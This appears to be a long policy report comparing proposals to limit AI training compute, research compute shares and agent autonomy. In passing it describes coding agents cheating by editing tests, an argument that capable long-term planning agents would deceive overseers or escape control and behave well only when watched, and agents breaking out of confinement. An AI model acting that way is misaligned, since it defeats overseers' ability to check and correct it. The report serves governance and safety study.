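Past training runs give some evidence against a figure as low as 10²⁰ FLOP, at least for known methods. DeepSeek-V3 took 30,000 times as much computation and is not a superintelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and none of them was a superintelligence either. The case for 10²⁰ therefore depends on a method that nobody has yet found or made public. Such a method is hard to rule out, and past models provide little evidence about it.

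The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training because Scher and colleagues see three ways in which research could defeat a FLOP ceiling. Algorithms could improve steadily until ordinary computers became dangerous. A single discovery could produce roughly two years of progress at once, as the transformer, the design behind current language models, may have done when it cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Researchers could also find an approach outside deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which current AI depends. Such an approach would probably need far less computing power, and Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would not survive if one succeeded.

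Lowering the ceiling cannot remove this risk, because each reduction makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would have to watch individual computers well before the ceiling reached 10²⁰ operations. If a drafter thinks 10²⁴ is too dangerous, lowering the ceiling to 10²³ would help only if inspectors could still catch a run that takes 73 days on 16 chips. Once the ceiling is as low as inspectors can enforce, any further safety has to come from controls on research or from knowing who is doing it.

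Some recent evidence makes the gamble look worse. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Even so, 10²⁶ is a hundred times the MIRI draft's ceiling.

### Models already in ordinary use

The opposite objection is that 10²⁴ FLOP is far too low, because it would outlaw training models that people already use every day. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much computing power to train. Another commenter on MIRI's post pointed out that the European Union presumes systemic risk only from 10²⁵ FLOP and that California's law defines a frontier model at 10²⁶. Politicians might reject a ban that starts so far below current regulatory thresholds.

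However, the draft would ban only the training of new models of that size, and people could still use existing ones. This is partly because anyone can download many of the older models, and Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from running them. They do think governments could prevent large modifications, so the draft sets a separate ceiling for post-training.

That ceiling leaves room for substantial updates to existing models. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so training it takes about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A developer could train it on another 450 billion tokens, about 3% of the amount used in its original training, before reaching 10²³ FLOP. That would be plenty to add recent news or adapt the model to medicine, for example. Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster if the compute used to generate the model's attempts also counted.

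Developers could also still train useful models from scratch, though the ceiling favours small models trained on many tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the ceiling. A dense model with 70 billion parameters would reach the ceiling after 2.4 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the 15 trillion that a developer might otherwise use.

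Arms treaties have set limits below what already existed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The START treaty of 1991 set limits that required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than four thousand nuclear warheads. The MIRI draft is less demanding in this respect, since nobody would have to delete a model.

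The comparison with European and Californian law is weaker than it looks, because the thresholds in those laws trigger duties, not a ban. The commenter suspected that lawmakers had chosen them more for political feasibility than for safety, and hoped the proposal would succeed. A MIRI author replied that the team had concentrated on the safety analysis and hoped it would also help current regulators. The reply is a fair defence of the reasoning, but it does not make the ban easier to pass.

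Under the ceiling, researchers could still examine and modify the large models of 2025, but they could not train a new one of that size to see whether a different method made it safer. Suppose a team wanted to remove all dangerous biology from the training data and compare the result with an ordinary model. It would have to train from scratch, so it would need either to use a small model or to get special permission. A drafter who expects safety research to need such experiments should provide for them in the licence rather than assume that access to older models is enough.

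Exempting older models also gives developers a reason to hurry. A company that saw an agreement coming could try to finish its largest run before the starting date and keep the result. The draft treats any further training of such a model as post-training but does not limit the model's original size. An earlier cut-off date, such as the day negotiations were announced, would reduce the incentive, although governments would then have to deal with models that companies had trained legally.

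The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits is intended to create a superintelligence. A research team that went over 10²⁴ FLOP by mistake could not simply answer that its project was harmless. This presumption makes the ceiling easier to enforce, but also makes it more important for the licence to allow for errors in estimating a run's FLOP.

### Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷

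Aguirre sets out much higher limits in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. His cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was more computation than had been used to train any AI system at the time. He chose it as a starting point and expected that the right number might be larger or smaller as people learned more about how capability grows with computation.

Aguirre's ceiling differs from MIRI's by a factor of a thousand, largely because the two expect a ceiling to do different things. Aguirre wants his caps to prevent runaway development towards superintelligence. He doubts that a computing limit could also prevent artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, unless the limit were quite low, so he relies on other rules for that. Developers of systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy would face strict liability, which makes them responsible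 for harm even if they were not negligent. A regulator would also license development in tiers, and the strictest tier would require quantitative safety guarantees before a developer could begin.

Unlike the MIRI draft's training ceilings, his limit on speed would also restrict how fast a finished model could run, and therefore how much work a group of AI agents could do in a day. A cluster running at his limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. His reporting thresholds have the same ratio, so a cluster running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) would also take about 116 days to reach 10²⁵ operations.

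Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips themselves. Many chips already have security features that tie hardware to approved software. A regulator could use such features to restrict which chips connect to one another, or to license a fixed number of operations at a time and refuse to license more if the user broke the rules. For research, this metering could physically enforce the ceiling on an experiment, rather than relying on the researchers' promise to stay under it.

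Aguirre admits that the caps would become harder to maintain as chips get faster and algorithms improve. A higher ceiling would need fewer inspections at first, because only a handful of companies could afford to reach it. But it would permit every training run below 10²⁷ FLOP unless the liability rules and licences worked. Congress or a treaty body that adopted Aguirre's number without the rest of his plan would get much less protection than he intended.

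### The American proposals at 10²⁵

The Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on AI systems whose training computation reaches a set threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI systems as those trained on 10²⁵ or more floating-point operations. The pause would begin at once and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

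This makes 10²⁵ a temporary ceiling with no fixed end date. If Congress created the department but gave it too little money to hire staff, the pause could continue for years. Opponents of the ban could shorten the pause only by helping to set up the regulator, which may be what the sponsors want. The bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

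A laboratory could train another DeepSeek-V3 during the pause, since that takes less than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The effect on smaller experiments is less clear. A pause on training new systems would let researchers fine-tune existing models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but a pause on all development of such models would stop even a tiny study of them. A separate allowance for post-training, like the one in the MIRI draft, would remove this ambiguity.

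The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence depends on what a system can do, regardless of training compute, so a model trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP could still fall under it. This protects against dangerous small models, but researchers have no compute limit below which an experiment is guaranteed to be legal.

Anthropic's draft uses the same figure of 10²⁵ for a much milder purpose. The framework behind it would require covered developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and admit independent evaluators. Crossing the threshold would not stop a training run. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc,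 2026), the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, and safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the threshold is too low. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundred times below the leading models, and that compliance costs could give rich laboratories an advantage over smaller ones.

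The objection is strong against a threshold in FLOP alone. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will keep falling. But Anthropic's framework also requires a company to meet a threshold for revenue or research spending. If the bill keeps that test, few start-ups would qualify until they were large businesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered a similar charge in August 2026, when he told critics that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026).

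Raising the threshold to the 10²⁷ FLOP that Sacks associates with leading models would miss most of the Claude models of 2026, including some of the most capable. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, uses a middle figure. It defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to Congress Docket. The mention of integers is worth copying, because a developer could otherwise argue that training with whole numbers does not count.

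Anthropic expects that dangerous models may come to need less computation, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense. It proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. Its revenue and spending test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but would suit a research ceiling badly because the danger of an experiment does not depend on how much its owner earns. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, which organisations with far less than $500 million in revenue can afford.

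## Limiting the share of computing power spent on capabilities research

If a rule limits only the computing power used in each training run, a company can still run thousands of small experiments and use whatever works to make its next permitted model stronger. Some proposals would therefore limit how much of an organisation's total computing power goes into making AI more capable.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power used to develop 36 improvements in training methods that went into DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, based on the papers that introduced them. The experiments in the original transformer paper ran on one machine with eight chips and used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/250 of the amount at which the MIRI draft agreement starts to require approval. Nine of the 36 improvements needed hardly any FLOP because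 they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and required only brief testing. Even a cap equal to the training computation of GPT-2, a 2019 model that took a little over 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the research used more computation than they show. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have found ways to test their ideas with less computation. Among experiments that used a significant amount of computation, the total also rose about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 if the trend continued. A cap that would have blocked little past research could block more research by then.

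Delaying large training runs while research on algorithms continues also creates a problem that Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls a "software overhang". Better methods pile up unused, and capabilities jump once a government approves the next large run. In the meantime, the methods may leak to other developers or be stolen.

### How much goes to experiments

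AI companies use most of their research and development computing power for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work, rather than for the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing power in 2024, with 9.6% going to final training runs. Of the two Chinese companies that published their accounts before listing in Hong Kong, MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million on final runs and Z.ai spent 12.3% of its $216 million.

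The estimates cover only three companies, have wide margins of error, and measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Still, a rule that covered only final runs would miss most of what these companies paid for.

Even with a ceiling on each training run, a large AI company could do hundreds of runs a month. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and reports that the company split its computing power that year roughly evenly between research and serving users. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, half of that capacity performs about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, enough for about 900 training runs at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, or perhaps 300 if experiments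 used the chips a third as efficiently.

### Dean and Larsen's proposal

The most detailed plan for limiting the total is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The plan would have companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an outsider verify it, and then move much of that power from capabilities research to other work. Companies could adopt the plan voluntarily, or a law could require it. No bill contains it so far, although the clause in the SAFE AI Act discussion draft on limiting "inputs" to development could presumably support something similar.

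A company would first log every job run on its chips and the chip-hours each one used. For a research job, the log would record the owner, the code and data used, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the result. The company would log its own use of its models as a separate category, with links to any research jobs the models launched.

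The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using both AI classifiers and people. It would also estimate its idle capacity, including spare chips, machines that are down and new racks not yet in use, so that the shares add up to the whole fleet.

Counting chip-hours avoids several disputes about counting FLOP. Numerical precision doesn't affect the count, and nobody has to decide whether a hyperparameter search belongs to the main run, because both use up the same allowance. However, an hour counts the same whether the chip is busy or underused, so a company could do more research under the same limit by running its experiments more efficiently.

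Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish the results every two weeks. Each report would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, which the company would pick at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing power classified outside capabilities actually belonged there, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance would be about 45%. To catch the error, someone would also have to recognise it from the project's description.

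Finally, a third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry a penalty. They would start by adding the disclosures to the safety plans that California's law already requires. Later, the disclosures could become part of a company's financial reporting, which carries more liability.

Some of the measurement such a limit would need has begun without a law. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed the allocation of computing power as one of three public measures, which the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of AI research compute in a single week, 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

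Dean and Larsen illustrate the reallocation with a hypothetical company that cuts the share of its computing power spent on capabilities work from 66% to 20%. Both figures include customer use that feeds back into training.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | about 1% |
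| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The starting point is plausible in at least one respect. Other research takes 4 of the 68 points that go to research and development, or about 6%, which matches Anthropic's figure for safety, though the two categories may not be exactly the same. The change would raise that share to 37%.

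How long a delay this would cause is far less certain. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's international agreement. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

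The plan also depends on accurate reports. Dean and Larsen concede that companies could misreport their work, deliberately or not, and that the basic method would fail under strong pressure to misreport. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities research could be using 26%. This would still be far below 66%, but under a 5% cap the error could be larger than the entire allowance.

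### What counts as capabilities work

Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any inference that supports these activities. They admit the definition has many unclear cases, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as no company can get large capability gains from work it has put outside this category.

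Westover and Sheffield (2026) define the activities such a limit would cover in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, on which Larsen gave feedback. They want the limit to slow AI progress substantially even if companies relabel their projects, and they want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify a given activity. They exclude narrow safety work and narrow product development so that companies can use the rest of their computing power to improve safety and to give outsiders access to models, which they say spreads power and information. Counting everything an AI company does would be simpler, and they would drop either exception if it proved too hard to judge.

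In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss something that speeds up progress, because an unnecessary entry uses up some of one company's allowance, while a missed one weakens the limit for everybody. They worry little about activities that use hardly any computing power. That makes sense for a limit on totals, but based on Barnett's figures, such a limit could miss some of the most valuable ideas.

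Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents. In two weeks, these chips provide 33.6 million H100-hours, of which a 20% cap would allow 6.72 million for capabilities work. One team wants to stop the company's coding agents from cheating, such as by editing the tests that check their programs. The team spends 100,000 H100-hours measuring how often the current model cheats and 500,000 training a new version that earns no reward for cheating. The new version cheats less and also writes more programs that work, since only real solutions now score well.

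All 500,000 hours of training would count as capabilities work, whatever the team's motives, and would use about 7.4% of the allowance. The measurements would probably not count if the team only published the results. If the team used the results to choose the training settings, the measurements would support capabilities work and would also count, bringing the total to 600,000 hours, or 8.9% of the allowance.

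Counting the whole project toward the limit avoids disputes over how much of the training was safety work. An auditor can check how long the chips ran but has no way to check that share. Dividing the hours by purpose might seem fairer, but if the company declared the training to be 80% safety work, only 100,000 of the 500,000 hours would count, and other teams could use the remaining 400,000 to make the next model more capable.

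The drawback is that the safety team competes for the same computing hours as teams whose work brings in more money. A manager might keep the safety measurements but drop the training that would have fixed the problem they revealed. A drafter could reserve part of the capabilities allowance for projects that also improve safety. If an auditor wrongly accepted a project as safety work, total capabilities research would still stay within the limit.

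*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposed minimums for other uses to avoid the classification problem. For example, companies would have to devote 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research whose results and code they published, leaving 5% for capabilities. Companies would have little reason to do capabilities research in the safety portion, since competitors would benefit from anything published. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, though, and it worried that companies would keep their best code out of research they had to publish. Publication would also conflict with efforts to slow the spread of better algorithms, because any that the safety research produced would reach every developer.

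### Rules triggered by total spending

A limit that applies to a whole organisation needs a rule for which organisations it covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering companies based on their annual spending on AI research or computing power. They expect five to ten firms in the United States to be developing frontier AI. Their test would trigger duties, light or strict, but would not itself limit spending. The same test could determine which organisations must disclose under Dean and Larsen's plan.

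One argument for looking at companies is that the computation used to train a model has become a worse guide to its abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but training it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a Californian bill of that year. A test based on spending would have covered OpenAI whatever the size of its models.

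A rule about companies rather than models would also settle a question that becomes harder as AI does more of the research. Suppose a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. If the rule were about models, lawmakers would have to decide whether the duties that apply to the first model also apply to the second, and what happens if people did half of the work. A rule about companies would cover both models for as long as the company spends enough.

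Such a rule would not cover small organisations. This is reasonable for disclosure, because a university group could hardly afford a full log and a permanent auditor. But as a limit on research, the rule would have the same gap as Anthropic's revenue and spending test, so a drafter would still need rules on individual experiments that applied to everyone, such as a per-run ceiling or the MIRI draft's restrictions on kinds of research.

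### What a share does not limit

A company that keeps to a 20% cap can still use the whole allowance on one model. Twenty percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents. At realistic speeds, these could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the most that Aguirre's plan would allow, in 83 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two hours. The cap would slow the company's research as a whole, but an inspector who confirmed that the company was keeping to it could not conclude that any particular experiment was safe.

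Adding a per-run ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would prevent the very large run but still allow about 360 runs of the maximum size each month. The same capacity could complete all the experiments in the transformer paper in less than a second. The two limits together would therefore not stop a team from finding the next important idea in a small experiment, but they would slow the testing of many ideas at large scale, where companies seem to spend much of their research money.

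A percentage limit also permits more research as the company's computing power grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A cut from 66% to 20% reduces the computing power for capabilities research by a factor of 3.3, but at that rate of growth the company would be back to the original amount in about ten months. A limit set as a fixed number of chip-hours or FLOP would not rise with the company's growth. Barnett gives the example of 10²¹ FLOP per month, which is about what one H100 can do in a month. A limit for a large company could be thousands of times higher and still be strict.

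The AI Futures Project raised a related objection to constant shares in August, which is that most of the delay comes while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would rather have the extra time later, when the risks are greater and the systems could help with safety research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes to shift resources only after automated AI research passes a defined risk threshold. This would be less of a burden in the meantime, but it depends on someone noticing in time that the threshold has been passed. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a cap with a rule that companies may use only models several months old for AI research. They consider the cap about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, because the cap has an immediate effect and the lag helps more in the long run.

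It also matters who gives up computing power for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which this computing power can come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers early on reduced the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk was lower. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research reduced the probability by less than one additional percentage point. This seems to count against Dean and Larsen's plan, in which customers get more computing power. But Gan's model sets a deadline for every capability milestone, so it cannot show the effect of the much longer delay that proposals for a ban are meant to provide.

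## Limiting how autonomous the systems under study may be

Limits on training computation do not restrict what a laboratory lets a finished model do. A system's autonomy, or how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps, depends heavily on the software around the model. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent by writing a loop that gives the model a task, runs whatever command it produces, saves the result in a notes file and prompts it for the next command.

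A model trained with less computation can act more independently than one trained with more. The first version of GPT-4 mostly answered questions. DeepSeek-V3 took at most a third as much computation to train, but if a team connects it to a command line and a file of notes, it can work on a long programming task with nobody watching. If it reads and writes a million tokens during the task, that takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of inference, or about twelve minutes on one H100. Training thresholds don't apply to this computation.

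A rule on autonomy can limit either what a model is able to do or what a laboratory allows it to do. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, but the laboratory decides in advance which tools the model gets and who supervises it. Most published proposals nevertheless define their limits by ability.

### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre would regulate a system according to how many of three properties it has. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human define a system as strongly autonomous if it performs, or could easily be made to perform, many-step tasks or complex real-world actions "without significant human oversight or intervention". Strong generality means that a system has a wide range of uses, including tasks it was not trained for. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

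| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, with a killswitch that nobody can remove |
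| RT-4 | Above Aguirre's compute caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Aguirre's examples for each property lead to some odd results. GPT-4 counts as general but neither autonomous nor expert, so its developer would have had no duties before training. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned by itself to play chess, Go and video games, counts as both general and expert. Its developer would have had to register it, although it only plays games.

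OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that works through problems step by step, is on Aguirre's list of expert systems and is clearly general. Its tier therefore depends on whether someone could easily make it autonomous. A competent student can write the loop described above in an afternoon, so o3 would probably belong in RT-3. The same is true of almost any recent language model that can use a command line. In practice, the autonomy test would no longer distinguish between language models, and a model's tier would depend on how expert it was.

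A university team training a model with 8 billion parameters would probably only have to register under RT-2, because such a model is general and easy to turn into an agent but well below expert level at most things. A company training a much stronger model would need approval in advance, when it could only guess whether the model would match human experts. A drafter who adopts the tiers should say what happens if the guess is wrong. The licence could, for example, require tests at fixed points during training and a halt once the results indicate a higher tier.

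Aguirre also offers relief from strict liability to developers of "passive" systems, which have very little ability to act or perform complex tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. The condition about modification prevents a developer from claiming the exemption by selling a capable model without tools, but it also makes the exemption hard for anyone working on large language models to use. Passive systems can still be dangerous, and Aguirre notes in Keep the Future Human that a model with expert knowledge of virology should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

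The Future of Life Institute recommends similar tiers and describes autonomy as "independence of action". That is a fair summary, but an inspector could not test for it.

### ControlAI's prohibited capabilities

*A Narrow Path*, a plan ControlAI published in 2024, relies on outright prohibitions. Aguirre endorses it but expects it to need even more political will than his own plan, because it would put all frontier development under a single international body.

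ControlAI has also written briefs for British and American lawmakers. The British version of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a licence for large training runs and four prohibitions that would apply to models of any size. If a developer broke the prohibitions, a regulator could revoke its licence, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

The ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, would affect few experiments today. The ban on "unbounded" AI would affect many more because it covers any system without a safety case, which the brief describes as a robust argument that the AI won't use the capabilities of concern. A team with a small model could argue that the model lacks those capabilities. Before building a strong model, a team would need a convincing argument about how it will behave, and nobody yet knows how to make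 such an argument reliably.

The third prohibition, on "environmental breakout", covers access to outside systems and networks as well as escape. The regulator could forbid such access "even with authorisation" if it considered the design unsafe, so a laboratory's permission would not guarantee that its agent could use the internet. This is the easiest of the four prohibitions to apply before an experiment, because an inspector can check how the team has connected its machines.

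The last rule says that AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly ones that people did not write directly. All neural networks fit that description, because training sets their parameters. Read literally, the rule would stop a laboratory from using one model to write training text for another, or to grade another's answers during reinforcement learning. It might also stop a programmer from accepting a chatbot's correction to a training script. The American version of ControlAI's brief gives the purpose as preventing "runaway AI development out of human control", which suggests a narrower rule. A drafter could prohibit AI systems from changing or training other models unless a person has approved the change.

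ControlAI also proposes an application licence for people who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless their modifications made the model significantly more capable. If the regulator counted new tools and memory as modifications, this licence would cover the software that turns a model into an agent, which the training licence does not cover.

### The Sanders-Casar bill's precursor characteristics

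The Sanders-Casar bill would also ban systems far weaker than superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Any one of them would make a system illegal. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers and, as Roll Call reports, deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and modifying the system's own functions.

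Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. The ban on possession would matter a great deal to universities. A department that had downloaded a strong open model would have to delete it if the model could greatly accelerate AI research, even if nobody had used it for that. Keeping the model on an isolated machine would not exempt the department, because the bill bans systems based on what they are capable of, whatever the laboratory permits them to do.

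The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that, by this account, the bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories are developing now. The sponsors may well intend this, since they also want to pause advanced development, but the bill gives laboratories no way to tell which models remain legal. Reason also objects to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection is weaker, because a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe has to apply before it happens.

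The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A laboratory that trained a strong model without testing it might be reckless, but if it tested the model and found a listed characteristic, it would learn that it already possessed an illegal system. To avoid discouraging tests, the bill would need to give laboratories a short period to report the finding and secure or delete the model.

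Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, so a shorter bill would have to define it.

### Long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed a more precise target in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 policy article in *Science*. They would ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period.

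The argument starts from reinforcement learning. If a developer builds an agent to maximise its reward over a long period, and people can withhold that reward, an agent that plans well enough would find that it could get more reward by deceiving those people or taking away their control. The same reasoning applies to other long-term goals, because people who can switch an agent off can usually prevent it from achieving them.

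Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing could reveal this danger in time. A test that gives a very capable agent a real opportunity to escape control is itself dangerous. Without that opportunity, the agent may recognise that it can't escape and behave well, so the result means little. They conclude that governments should prohibit such agents before anyone builds them and control the resources needed to build them, including computing power.

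This approach is well suited to laboratories because an inspector can read the training code in advance. The code specifies what the system is rewarded for and how many steps it takes before receiving the reward. A licence could, for example, allow reinforcement learning on tasks of up to 50 steps and require approval for longer ones. Such a limit would go beyond what the article proposes, but it would define "long-term" in a way that people could check.

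The hardest words to define are "sufficiently capable", which the article leaves to regulators. Developers already train coding agents by rewarding them for completing whole programming tasks, and would dispute that a task lasting a few hours is long-term. The definition also depends on what the designer intended. A model trained only to imitate human writing learns something about planning from that writing, and a laboratory can make it pursue a long-term goal by running it in a simple loop. A rule about training objectives would not cover that experiment, so regulators would also need a rule about how laboratories run their models.

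### Measures that a licence could use

Each of the following measures could go into a licence as a number or a condition.

| Measure | Available before training? | What an inspector would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task completed | No, only a forecast from past models | Test results |
| Tools and permissions | Yes, the laboratory chooses them | Network settings, accounts and logs |
| Human approval of steps | The rule, yes; how well it works, no | Approval records and time per decision |
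| Number of copies | Yes, the laboratory chooses it | Chips and job records |
| Level on an autonomy scale | Yes, if the scale rates the design | The program around the model |

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to how long each task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success. In METR's original study, published in March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and the figure for the best model available had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

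At that rate, the best models would have reached about eight hours by December 2026. Progress seems to have been faster. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research and development tasks that would take its staff days. This suggests that a licence limit based on the old trend would have been out of date within two years, although OpenAI's statement is not a measurement by METR's method.

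Long time horizons are also hard to measure, because few tests contain tasks that take people several days. In February 2026, METR initially estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. If a licence had set the limit at 24 hours, neither the laboratory nor the regulator could have shown whether the model complied.

The time horizon is also easy to misread. An eight-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. The agent might finish that task in 20 minutes, or run for days on an easier one. A 50% success rate is also far from reliable. The best model in the 2025 study reached 80% success only on tasks that took people about 15 minutes or less. A time-horizon threshold would therefore work better as a trigger for closer supervision than as the boundary of a criminal offence.

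Limits on tools are much easier to write. A licence could specify that agents run on machines without internet access, hold no passwords or payment accounts, and cannot start training runs. The laboratory knows before the experiment begins whether it meets these conditions, and an inspector can check them without assessing the model. The limits fail if the agent finds a flaw in the software that confines it, so they become less dependable as models get better at hacking. They also make it hard to study how agents behave on the open internet.

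People have trouble approving actions as fast as agents propose them, although human approval seems like the most direct control. Suppose a laboratory runs 430 agents, each of which proposes one action a minute. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per action, it needs about 215 reviewers working without a break. The laboratory could require approval only for important actions, such as changing a training program or contacting an outside system, but then someone has to identify those actions correctly in advance.

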